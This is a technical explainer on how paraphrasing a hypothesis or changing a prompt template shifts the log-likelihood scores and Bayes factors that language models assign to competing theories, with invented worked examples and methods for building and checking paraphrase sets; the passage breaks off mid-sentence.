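# How Rewording and Prompt Format Change the Scores Language Models Give to Hypotheses

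## What a hypothesis score is and where wording enters it

A large language model is a neural network that, given the start of a text, computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing by raising the probability of whatever actually came next. Chatbots use these probabilities to choose words, but researchers can also use them to compare theories. A researcher writes a theory in plain words, puts the observations after it, and uses the model's probabilities to calculate how probable the observations are given the theory. The researcher then does the same with a rival theory. The theory that makes the observations more probable scores better, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, turns the scores into a probability for each theory.

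A language model takes in a hypothesis as a string of text, and the same claim can be written as different strings. "A timer turns the lamp off" and "The lamp goes off on a timer" make the same claim, but the model computes different numbers after each. The difference can be large enough to change which hypothesis scores highest.

### From tokens to a score

Language models split text into tokens, short pieces that are often whole words. The probability of a string is then a product over its tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, a decomposition that Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

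$$P(\text{string})=\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people add the logarithms instead. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gap of 1 nat between two log-probabilities means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

Suppose a model is given the theory "A timer turns the hall lamp off at nine every evening", followed by the observation "On Tuesday the lamp went out at nine." (The lamp, the theories about it and all their numbers are invented, here and below.) The model might give the nine tokens of the observation, including the full stop, log-probabilities of −1.2, −2.0, −0.3, −0.5, −1.6, −0.3, −1.1, −1.4 and −0.6. These add up to −9 nats, a probability of about 1 in 8,100. This low probability is not in itself evidence against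 the theory, because any particular sentence is improbable when so many others could have been written about Tuesday. The score is meaningful only when compared with the score the same observation gets under another theory.

In general, take a theory in some wording $w$, placed in a template $t$ (the fixed text and layout around it: labels, separators, instructions). Its score on data $D$ with tokens $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ is

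$$S(w,t)=\log p(D\mid t,w)=\sum_i \log p(d_i\mid t,w,d_{1:i-1}).$$

The sum runs only over the tokens of the data. The model conditions on the theory and the template, which come before the data, so they change the probabilities of the data tokens but add no terms to the sum.

Bayes' rule says that belief in a theory after the data (the posterior) is proportional to belief before the data (the prior) times the probability of the data under the theory (the likelihood). For two theories A and B the rule is simplest in logarithms:

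$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\bigl(S_A-S_B\bigr).$$

The ratio of the two likelihoods is the Bayes factor, so $S_A-S_B$ is the log Bayes factor in nats. If the observations are independent given the theory, their scores add. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses this form for concepts written as English phrases. Wording effects also add if they shift the scores in the same direction each time, so a shift of 0.4 nats per observation becomes 4 nats after ten observations.

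Some Bayes factors can be computed from a language model without putting the hypotheses into words, so they don't depend on how the hypotheses are phrased. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compares the hypothesis that a grammar produced a sentence with the hypothesis that its words were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The language model's distribution stands in for the grammar, so the log Bayes factor is the sentence's log-probability under the model plus its length times the log of the vocabulary size.

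*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures the prior, likelihood and posterior as token log-probabilities. In its novelist category, the prior is the log-probability of "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare" after text that mentions a discussion of literature and continues "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the log-probability of a piece of evidence, a stated taste for reading social observers, after the author's name. The posterior is the log-probability of the name after the evidence. If a model followed Bayes' rule, the shift in log-odds between two authors would equal the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence. Across five families of models with up to about 14 billion parameters, the observed shifts correlated with the predicted ones (0.48 to 0.74 in the models tabulated), and more strongly in larger models. But the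 shifts were too small, with a slope between 0.30 and 0.48 where 1 would be correct.

Reading a posterior directly off a model and computing one from its likelihoods give different answers. The computed posterior obeys Bayes' rule by construction, so the remaining concern is the quality of its inputs. Imran and colleagues kept the lead-in phrases fixed within each category, so their results do not show how much rephrasing would have changed the scores. They also warn that summed token probabilities are only a proxy, and possibly a poor one, for a model's credence in a proposition.

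### An example in which the wording decides

Theory A is that a timer controls the hall lamp. Theory B is that the last person to leave the hall switches it off. The observation is the sentence about Tuesday, and the two theories start with equal priors. Theory A comes in three wordings:

- A1: "A timer turns the hall lamp off at nine every evening."
- A2: "Each day at 9 p.m. a timer cuts the power to the hall lamp."
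- A3: "The hall lamp is on a daily timer, with switch-off set for 21:00."

Theory B also has three wordings, and happens to score the same in all of them.

| Wording used | Score of A (nats) | Score of B (nats) | Log Bayes factor, A over B | Odds | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −9 | −11 | +2 | 7.4 to 1 for A | 0.88 |
| Second | −13 | −11 | −2 | 7.4 to 1 for B | 0.12 |
| Third | −13 | −11 | −2 | 7.4 to 1 for B | 0.12 |

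*All figures invented for illustration.*

With correct arithmetic, a researcher who wrote A1 would report fairly good evidence for the timer, and one who wrote A2 would report equally good evidence against it. Most of the wordings favour B, and the two usual ways of averaging A's scores give different winners.

Suppose that seven of the nine tokens have the same log-probabilities under A2 as under A1, and the 4-nat drop comes from the other two. "Went" falls from −1.6 to −2.2, and "nine" falls from −1.4 to −4.8, because after a sentence containing "9 p.m." the model puts most of its probability on the numeral. Almost all of the reversal then comes from how the time is written, which is unrelated to lamps.

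### The theory as text the model conditions on

The example goes wrong here, where invariance is required. A1 and A2 describe the same state of affairs, so the lamp's behaviour must have the same probability given either one. The requirement that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability is called extensionality.

The usual argument for such rules is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books to test whether language models follow these rules, including extensionality. If an agent gives a claim probability 0.6 in one wording and 0.5 in another, and will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell it a ticket on the claim for 0.60, buy the same ticket back under the other wording for 0.50, and keep 0.10 whether or not the claim is true.

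The 4-nat gap may not be an error, because the model predicts text, and a document that opens with "9 p.m." will probably keep using "9 p.m." The −4.8 for "nine" may be an excellent forecast about documents. The problem arises when someone treats that forecast as a likelihood about lamps. Better text prediction would not obviously close the gap and might well widen it.

Extensionality applies only when the wordings make the same claim. If A2 had said "most days", a lower score could be correct.

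### The data as text the model scores

Rewording the data is a different matter, since the score itself is allowed to change. "At nine o'clock on Tuesday evening the lamp in the hall went out" has more tokens and will usually get a lower log-probability under every theory. That is harmless so long as every theory pays the same extra cost. Write $e$ for the event and $s$ for the sentence that reports it. Since the sentence implies the event,

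$$\log\frac{p(s\mid A)}{p(s\mid B)}=\log\frac{p(e\mid A)}{p(e\mid B)}+\log\frac{p(s\mid e,A)}{p(s\mid e,B)}.$$

The first term on the right is the Bayes factor that the researcher wants. The last term measures how much the theories differ over the choice of words for an event that has already happened, and it should be zero. The difference between scores must therefore stay fixed under rewording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) states the general standard that the scientific probability model and the evidence define the reference posterior, regardless of how the evidence is worded.

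The minimum precaution is therefore to score exactly the same data string under every theory. This removes the effect of length but not the last term. In the example, the data string never changed, yet the log-probability of "nine" was 3.4 nats lower after A2 than after A1. If the observation had said "9 p.m.", A2 would probably have scored higher than A1. A data string that looks neutral may still favour whichever theory shares its vocabulary.

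Some applications avoid the issue because their data are not text. The concept learner in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* compares an English phrase with a non-linguistic item, so there is no data sentence to rephrase.

### The theory as text the model scores

Bayes' rule also needs priors, and a language model can supply those as well, by scoring the theory's own words. Here nobody should want two wordings to get equal probabilities. A clumsy thirty-word version of the timer theory is a rarer string than a crisp ten-word one, and the model is right to give it less. The quantity that belongs to the theory is a total,

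$$P(T)=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{wordings of }T} p(w),$$

and the total should not depend on which wording the researcher had in mind. Nobody can list every wording of a theory, however, and the shortcut is to insert the probability of a single string. Belief in the theory then depends on how wordy its author was.

This effect can easily be larger than in the example so far. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) adopt a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to express a theory in some chosen language, to favour simple theories as Occam's razor advises. If length is measured on a single English wording, ten superfluous bits lower the prior by a factor of 1,024, or 6.9 nats, well over the 4 nats that separate A1 from A2. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues present the choice of language as an important open question, which includes the choice of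 wording if the language is English.

One way to avoid this problem is to fix the prior without using the model. Filbry and colleagues do this in their tests of belief updating, and the lamp example does it by giving equal priors to a short list of theories. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), whose method keeps a population of written hypotheses and updates it against data, instead has a model generate the starting hypotheses and treats them as samples from the prior. It never computes the prior probability of any hypothesis, a calculation the paper calls intractable. As a result, the rule for accepting a revised hypothesis omits both the prior ratio and the correction for how likely the model was to propose the revision. Zhang, Lian and Li say the algorithm therefore targets a distribution close to the posterior but not exactly the posterior. Sampling also depends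 on wording, since a theory with many phrasings can turn up many times.

### Token log-probabilities, stated probabilities and predictions

The scores discussed so far use token log-probabilities, but much of the published evidence on rewording concerns the probability a model states when asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable. One can be well calibrated (claims given 80% come true about 80% of the time) while the other is not. Token probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a language model, whereas a stated probability is more text, generated in reply to a question that has its own wording.

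Studies disagree on whether it is better to ask a model for its judgment or to read its probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested knowledge of language and found that asking models for judgments gave worse results than reading their string probabilities. They also regretted that closed commercial interfaces restrict access to those probabilities. Findings on confidence in answers are mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one comparison that favours stated confidence and another that favours token confidence for less common questions, then shows that the measurement method can change which does better even when the answers stay the same.

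Stated probabilities change with wording. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events, with ten scenarios to test each of three rules: extensionality, that probabilities sum to one, and that no event is more probable than a broader event that contains it. When each question had its own chat, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rates dropped sharply, to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. The separate-chat result is the relevant one for scoring theories, because each wording is normally scored in a fresh context.

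Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models questions in three phrasings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that", "Estimate the probability that") and compared each direct answer with one assembled from the same model's answers to sub-questions. Across the phrasings, the gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of 0.16 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, the steadiest model, and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures are in nats, because the log-odds use natural logarithms, but they measure something different from the 4 nats in the lamp example. Potash changed the phrasing of the question rather than the theory, and did not score a data string.

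A likelihood can also be computed from a model's predictions, without using its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give a model a written hypothesis and have it predict labels. Each correct label adds $\log 0.95$ to the log-likelihood and each wrong one adds $\log 0.05$. For numerical data, the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of squared errors. This works with any model that returns answers, including those behind closed interfaces. The wording of the hypothesis still matters, but a paraphrase changes the score only if it changes a predicted label. Turning one right label into a wrong one lowers the score by $\log 19$, or 2.9 nats, which is enough to reverse the 2-nat lead that A has under A1.

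### Why anyone wants a posterior over written theories

Hu and colleagues model reasoning as a hidden piece of text $Z$ that explains how a question $X$ leads to an answer $Y$. In one example, $X$ is the review snippet "A deeply moving storyline", $Z$ is "This review expresses personal feelings" and $Y$ is the label "Subjective". A language model can easily compute $p(Z\mid X)$, which acts as a prior, and $p(Y\mid X,Z)$, which acts as a likelihood. Their product is the joint probability of $Z$ and $Y$ given $X$. Getting the posterior over $Z$ requires dividing this product by its sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute.

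Hu and colleagues address this by training a sampler called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. They start from a pretrained language model and use the joint probability under that same model as the reward. Reward-maximising training tends to settle on a few high-reward outputs, whereas a GFlowNet is supposed to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. They demonstrate the difference by asking a 6-billion-parameter model for uniformly random integers between 0 and 100. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between distributions, from 3.37 to about 0.0001, making the outputs almost exactly uniform. With ten labelled examples, the method beat standard supervised fine-tuning on the review task by 10.9 percentage points.

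When theories are written in words, though, a sampler that draws them in proportion to the reward is also affected by wording. The prior scores the explanation's text and the likelihood conditions on it, so the sampler reproduces the wording effects in both. If A1 and A2 had equal probability as strings, a perfectly trained sampler would still produce A1 about 55 times as often as A2, because a 4-nat difference in log-likelihood is a factor of about 55.

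Wording effects would matter more in Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Among other uses, it would serve as a guardrail on AI systems that act. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over the theories, each weighted by its posterior. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNets as one way to approximate that posterior, but acknowledge that such methods have so far handled only short theories in narrow domains. Averaging is meant to make the system cautious. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the system should report a substantial risk instead of assuming the harmless one is correct. But the estimated risk depends on the weights. If the timer theory were the one that predicted harm, rewriting A1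 as A2 would cut its weight from 0.88 to 0.12 and lower the estimated risk.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a newer version of the design, which works with probabilities of individual statements in natural language. The argument that the system will be accurate assumes that, once trained, it will interpret those statements as intended. To check this in any concrete implementation, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for paraphrase and translation invariance.

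## Building a set of rewordings that mean the same

A test of paraphrase invariance needs wordings that someone has already checked for equal meaning. If two wordings express slightly different theories, the gap between their scores may be real evidence, which averaging would discard. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the meanings differ. It is also safer to choose the final set before looking at any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to exclude a wording with an inconvenient score by deciding that it meant something different.

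### Kinds of rewording

Here is A1, "A timer turns the hall lamp off at nine every evening", after five kinds of change.

| Change | Result | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A timer switches the hall light off at nine every evening. | A "light" may be a ceiling fitting |
| Syntax | The hall lamp is turned off by a timer at nine every evening. | Little, apart from emphasis |
| Order | Every evening at nine, a timer turns the hall lamp off. | Little, apart from emphasis |
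| Register | Deactivation of the hall lamp occurs nightly at nine by means of a timer. | Suggests a manual or a building log |
| Notation | A timer turns the hall lamp off at 21:00 every day. | Makes numerals more likely in the text that follows |

*Invented examples.*

Synonyms need the most care because two words seldom match in every use. A2, the wording that reversed the verdict on the timer, said that the timer cut the power to the lamp. That makes no difference to whether the lamp went out on Tuesday. But if someone presses the lamp's switch at half past nine, the lamp stays dark under A2 and might well light up under A1. Two wordings can be equivalent for some data and not for others, so whoever builds the set of rewordings has to decide which outcomes the equivalence must cover.

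Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to trace a shift in score to its cause. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build AUGMENT, a framework for testing how rewording affects audits of language models for bias. They instruct a model to make only one kind of change: prepositions, synonyms, voice (active to passive), formal style, or a shift into African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each reworded 120 short passages, up to five times per kind of change. Human annotators accepted a paraphrase only if it made the requested change, kept the meaning and sounded like something a person would write.

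| Change | Rejected, GPT-4o | Rejected, DeepSeek-V3 | Share of GPT-4o rejections for meaning | Share of DeepSeek-V3 rejections for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Synonyms | 15.7% | 29.0% | 44.7% | 45.4% |
| Voice | 23.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Formal style | 8.1% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 34.9% |
| African American English | 36.4% | 19.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% |

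*Rejection rates calculated from the acceptance rates that Chataigner and colleagues report.*

Multiplying the table's columns shows that about 7% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek-V3's changed the meaning. These figures are minimums, because annotators gave each rejected paraphrase only one label, and failure to follow the instruction took priority over a change of meaning. For example, when GPT-4o changed the voice of a passage, it often dropped large parts of the content, but the table lists those cases as failures to follow the instruction. Both models are old and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but even a few percent matters in a set of ten wordings.

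Chataigner and colleagues also tried to replace the annotators with automatic filters. They checked meaning with similarity scores between the original and the paraphrase, but no single threshold separated good paraphrases from bad ones across all five kinds of change. They checked naturalness with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, but had to switch that filter off for African American English because it removed too many valid paraphrases. Anyone scoring theories has another reason to distrust the perplexity filter, because it discards wordings that are unusual for a language model, and those may change a score the most.

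### Human and model paraphrases

People vary their wording more than models do when they paraphrase. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) introduces ParaNLU, a dataset of paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the reader decides whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. For example, a man stands in front of a cashier, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the new sentence is "The man got a discount." For each problem, three paid online workers each wrote three paraphrases while the screen showed how many words they had reused. One author read every paraphrase in the context of its problem and kept 7,782, about 14% fewer than the 9,000 or so that this design calls for. Another author and two outside annotators judged a sample of 100, and the four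 agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

ParaNLU's standard for paraphrases is too loose for rewording a theory. A paraphrase has to keep the problem's correct answer, avoid contradicting the context and fit the situation. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" passes as a rewording of "The man got a discount" because both give the man more reason to smile. As theories, though, the two sentences differ, because if the next observation is a receipt with 10% taken off, a model should score the coupon version far higher.

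Srikanth and colleagues also had GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing model reword the originals without the surrounding context, and validated 7,295 of these paraphrases by the same standard. On all four source datasets, the human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and syntax. On three of the four, classifiers built on the older RoBERTa model were more consistent (right on every version of a problem, or wrong on every version) with the machine-written paraphrases than with the human ones. This result is about correct answers rather than log-probabilities, but it gives reason to suspect that a set written entirely by a model will understate the wording error.

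### Checking that the meanings match

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Statements with the same meaning entail each other, so the standard automatic check runs an entailment classifier in both directions.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with two others to build sets of equivalent questions. GPT-4.1-mini writes the candidates. A filter then removes near-copies, where the words shared with the original make up at least 80% of the shorter question. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the meaning has survived, and an entailment model must score the pair at least 0.75 in each direction. Human annotators agreed that the questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. One weakness is that the same model writes and judges the candidates. *Revealing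 what benchmark scores hide* (2026) keeps the entailment threshold but uses GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, asking them whether the two questions make the same assumptions and admit the same answer.

Even with an agreement rate above 90%, a set of paraphrases can still contain a bad one. If each of ten paraphrases independently has a 2% chance of being bad, the set has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad wording. If the chance for each is 8%, that rises to 57%. For a handful of theories, it is worth having a person read every wording, as Srikanth and colleagues did for thousands.

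Srikanth and colleagues considered two-way entailment for ParaNLU but decided it was too strict for their purpose. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested this strictness on 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question, one short and one long. For the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the short answer was just Darwin's name, and the long one added that he published it in 1859. The entailment score averaged over both directions was only 0.291, because a short answer does not entail the extra facts in the long one. This low score is a failure if the aim is to see whether two answers agree. For theories, the strictness is mostly desirable, since a theory with an extra claim is a different theory and may predict different data.

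Formal proof is an even stricter test. *SemantEq* (2026) tests whether mathematical statements written in a formal language are equivalent. It accepted none of the non-equivalent pairs in its test set, but it recognised only about 66% of the equivalent ones. That trade-off is reasonable for a paraphrase set, because a generator can always write more candidates, whereas a non-equivalent wording that gets in will look like model error. However, strict filtering also reduces variety. In ParaNLU, machine-written paraphrases were 3–4% more likely than human ones to pass two-way entailment, so a strict filter favours cautious rewordings.

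The checker also needs testing, and there are two easy ways to do it. The first is to give it pairs of identical statements. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) asked language models whether mathematical statements entailed exact copies of themselves. One of the 180 pairs was labelled as no entailment, which gives some idea of the noise in such a judge. The second is to add near-copies with altered meaning to the candidates and count how many the checker accepts. *ALEE* (2026) makes these by slightly altering a sentence's meaning and running entailment in both directions. It discards the altered copy if both directions come out as entailment or if either gets a probability above 0.8.

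None of these checks directly tests whether the wordings make the same predictions, which is what matters for a score. A direct test is to list possible outcomes, including some that are not in the data, and ask a judge how probable each one is under each wording. The judge should give a probability for the event itself rather than score a sentence describing it, so that shared vocabulary cannot affect the result. The judge should be a person, or at least not the model under test. If the model under test decides which wordings predict alike, it will reject every wording that it handles inconsistently, and the remaining set will make it look almost perfectly consistent.

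### A pair that only looks equivalent

Take a weaker version of the timer theory in two wordings:

- U1: "A timer usually turns the hall lamp off at nine."
- U2: "In most cases tested, a timer turned the hall lamp off at nine."

U1 is about what happens in general, including on future nights, while U2 is about a sample of past nights. A quick reader would probably still accept them as paraphrases, because scientists often infer the first from the second.

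Strictly, neither U1 nor U2 entails the other. If an electrician tested the timer on five nights in January and it worked on four, but it jammed for good in February, U2 is true and U1 is false. If the timer works nine nights in ten, but the electrician tested it only after complaints and it failed on most of those visits, U1 is true and U2 is false. An automatic classifier could still accept that U2 entails U1, because people infer general habits from samples and the classifier has learned from people's labels. It should be less likely to accept that U1 entails U2, because U1 does not imply that anyone ran a test.

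Human judges are more likely to notice a difference in meaning, such as the case of the jammed timer, if they are asked to "describe a situation in which one is true and the other false." Asking "Do these mean the same?" encourages them to say yes without looking for such cases.

The prediction check also puts a size on the difference. Say a judge gives a probability of 0.85 that the lamp goes off at nine on some new night under U1, and 0.65 under U2, because "most" could mean anything above half and the sample may not be typical. (These numbers are invented.) Now ten new nights come in, and the lamp goes off on nine of them. If the nights are independent, the log-likelihood of that record is

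$$9\ln 0.85+\ln 0.15\approx-3.36 \quad\text{under U1},\qquad 9\ln 0.65+\ln 0.35\approx-4.93\quad\text{under U2}.$$

The gap of about 1.6 nats, or odds of nearly 5 to 1, is evidence for U1 over U2. A researcher who had put both in one paraphrase set would have recorded the gap as wording error and tried to remove it. To avoid this, every version should replace the vague word with a specific frequency, such as "on about 85 nights in 100".

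### Do paraphrases have to be equally probable?

One objection to this whole effort is that even good paraphrases carry different information, so a model has no reason to treat them alike. The objection comes from a dispute over how to compare language models across languages. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) examined the practice of scoring translations of the same text and treating differences in score as differences in model quality. They argue that if such metrics tracked meaning, paraphrases within a single language would score about the same. In fact the scores differ, and whether English scores better or worse than German can depend on which German version of a sentence is in the test set.

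*Apples to Apples?* (2026) replies that most so-called paraphrases are only near-equivalents, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. Its example is the pair "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" The first is about knowing the rules, while the second might also be about whether a board is available or whether this is a good time for a game.

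About the probability of the strings themselves, this is right, and the case is stronger than the chess example suggests. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, whose authors are Hu, Wilcox, Song, Mahowald and Levy, writes the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ it might convey and over whether the speaker produced it grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

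$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m).$$

A "message" here includes the choice of wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" may describe exactly the same event, but they count as separate messages, so their probabilities can differ. The effect of the message can also outweigh the effect of the form. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth write about one moon. A theory's string probability is a poor prior because it mixes the effects of message and form in the same way.

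*Apples to Apples?* shows that the effect of wording can average out. Total log-probability ranked English and German consistently across different sets of human translations into German when the sample had around 500 sentences or more, but the ranking was unstable with 100 or fewer. The paper left out looser paraphrases and acknowledges that including them could change the result. Someone comparing theories on a few observations has far fewer than 500 sentences to average over.

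The argument has much less force against the demand that a theory's wordings predict the same data, because there the model conditions on the wording instead of scoring it. For a wording $w$ and data $D$,

$$p(D\mid w)=\frac{p(w,D)}{p(w)}.$$

If A3 is a thousand times rarer than A1 as a string, its denominator is a thousand times smaller, but the score is the same if its numerator is also a thousand times smaller. Nothing about how language models work requires a rare wording to give different predictions from a common one.

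The point about meaning does carry over. "Anna can play chess" and "Anna knows how to play chess" should give different probabilities to Anna playing a game on the train this afternoon, if only because the first may imply that she has a chess set with her. That makes them different theories, and the checks above are meant to keep them out of the same set of rewordings. If they do make the same predictions about every outcome that matters, the chess example gives no reason to accept different scores.

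A stronger version of the objection is that word choice in ordinary text is evidence about the world. A sentence about the "deactivation" of a lamp probably comes from a building with a maintenance department, and such buildings may have more reliable timers. A model that has learned this is using real information, even if rewording the sentence would leave its claim unchanged. In theory comparison, however, the researcher or a generator chose the wording for reasons unrelated to the lamp. The word "deactivation" is then not evidence about the timer, so any change it makes to the score is wording error, even though the same inference would be sensible for ordinary text.

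## Measuring how much rewording a theory moves its score

A researcher who has a checked set of wordings for each theory can measure the wording error with a table. Each row is a theory, and each cell holds the score of the same data under one wording of that theory. The researcher keeps the template fixed, since changing labels or layout also changes scores. Differences within a row then come from wording, but differences between rows also include real differences between the theories, so the next step is to separate the two.

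### Splitting the variance

In the lamp example, theory A scored −9, −13 and −13 nats in its three wordings, and theory B scored −11 in all three. A's average is −11.67, so B leads by 0.67 nats. The variance across wordings is 5.33 for A and 0 for B. The average of the two is 2.67, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 nats.

With $W$ wordings per theory, an average over a row still carries $1/W$ of the wording variance. The variance that belongs to the theories is what remains after subtracting it:

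$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{theory}}=\operatorname{Var}(\text{row averages})-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}.$$

For the lamp this gives 0.22 − 0.89 = −0.67. A variance can't be negative, so statisticians treat such an estimate as zero. Wording alone would typically make two such averages differ by about 1.3 nats, twice the observed gap, so the table gives no evidence that the theories differ. The pooled figure also hides that all of the spread is in A's row, so a write-up should give the spread for each theory as well.

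The spread in nats should be reported along with the share of wording choices that reverse the ranking, because a wording error of 2 nats is harmless when the theories are 30 nats apart but can change the winner when they are 1 nat apart. With three wordings of A and three of B, there are nine pairings, and A wins three of them and B wins six. Two researchers who each independently pick a pairing at random will therefore name different winners 44% of the time.

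In this table, A2 has no counterpart among B's wordings. If the researcher rewords every theory in the same ways, the columns become meaningful too. The new invented scores below include a third theory, that a motion sensor controls the lamp.

| Theory | Plain | Formal | Reordered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, timer | −9 | −12 | −12 | −11 |
| B, last person out | −12 | −13 | −11 | −12 |
| C, motion sensor | −12 | −14 | −13 | −13 |
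| Average | −11 | −13 | −12 | −12 |

*All figures invented for illustration.*

Formal wording lowers the theories' scores by 2 nats on average compared with plain wording. A shift that all the theories share cancels out of every Bayes factor, as long as the theories being compared use the same kind of wording. After subtracting the row and column averages, A scores 1 nat higher than expected in plain wording and 1 nat lower when reordered, and B does the opposite. These residuals have a variance of 1, against 0.67 for the shared shift. The wording error in a comparison of two theories therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.4 nats if their wordings match in kind and 1.8 if they don't. Matching takes no extra work and is worth doing, but it doesn't settle which theory ranks first here, since B still scores higher than A when both are reordered.

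Three wordings are too few to estimate the spread in a theory's scores reliably. If the scores are roughly normal, the uncertainty in an estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(W-1)}$ of its value, which is 50% for three wordings and 24% for ten. Every theory should also get the same number of wordings, and researchers should not report only the best one. The best of ten random draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With the lamp's 1.6-nat spread, a theory scored by the best of ten wordings would gain about 2.5 nats, on average, over one scored by a single wording.

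Recording a separate score for each observation also helps, because a total score can't show whether the shifts from rewording mostly cancel or add up. With the same shift of about 0.4 nats per observation, if the signs are random, the shifts total around 4 nats over 100 observations, while the evidence for the better theory grows in proportion to the number of observations and soon becomes much larger. If the shifts all have the same sign, they total 40 nats, and more data won't help because the error grows as fast as the evidence.

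### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Some of the spread in the table may have nothing to do with wording. The control is to run each prompt several times unchanged and measure how much the result varies.

This movement should be tiny for token log-probabilities, because reading them off a model involves no random draw. A shared server can still return slightly different values from one call to the next, because it groups requests differently and the rounding depends on the grouping. Stated probabilities can move more, because the model samples its reply and, if it reasons before answering, may reason differently each time.

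Subtracting the variance across repeats of a single wording from the variance across wordings leaves the variance due to wording. If log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 across wordings, each asked once, and 0.3 across repeats of a single wording, the wording accounts for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25-0.09}=0.4$. Counts of ranking reversals also need to be compared with repeats of a single wording, since some rankings will flip between identical runs.

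Without the control, a yes-or-no count of disagreements can overstate the effect of rewording. Suppose a model answers a question with 0.30 on 60% of runs and 0.35 on the other 40%. Asked the identical question twice, it gives different answers 48% of the time. A study that counts any difference as a failure would then report nearly half of its pairs as inconsistent even if it had reworded nothing.

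### The price of an inconsistency

One way to avoid counting trivial differences is to calculate how much money each inconsistency would cost a forecaster who bet on its own probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this for ten logical rules, including the rule that equivalent questions must get equal probabilities.

Take two questions P and Q that always have the same answer, and a forecaster that gives them probabilities $f_P$ and $f_Q$. Treat these as opening prices in a market where prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\log p-\log p_0$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)-\log(1-p_0)$ if it does not. (With fixed prices, as in the Dutch book described earlier, the bettor could repeat the same trade for ever and every inconsistency would cost an infinite amount.) The trader moves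 both questions to a common price $p$ and earns

$$2\log p-\log f_P-\log f_Q\quad\text{if the event happens},$$
$$2\log(1-p)-\log(1-f_P)-\log(1-f_Q)\quad\text{if it does not}.$$

The first amount rises with $p$ and the second falls. The trader's guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac12\left(\log\frac{f_P}{1-f_P}+\log\frac{f_Q}{1-f_Q}\right).$$

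The price that makes the two forecasts consistent is therefore their average in log-odds. Putting it back into either line gives the guaranteed profit, which is the measure of inconsistency:

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{f_Pf_Q}+\sqrt{(1-f_P)(1-f_Q)}\right).$$

For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the consistent price is 0.555 and the trader is sure of 0.095, in a market with a $1 subsidy. Any common price between 0.529 and 0.576 would make some profit whatever happened. For $n$ wordings the consistent price is again the average in log-odds, and

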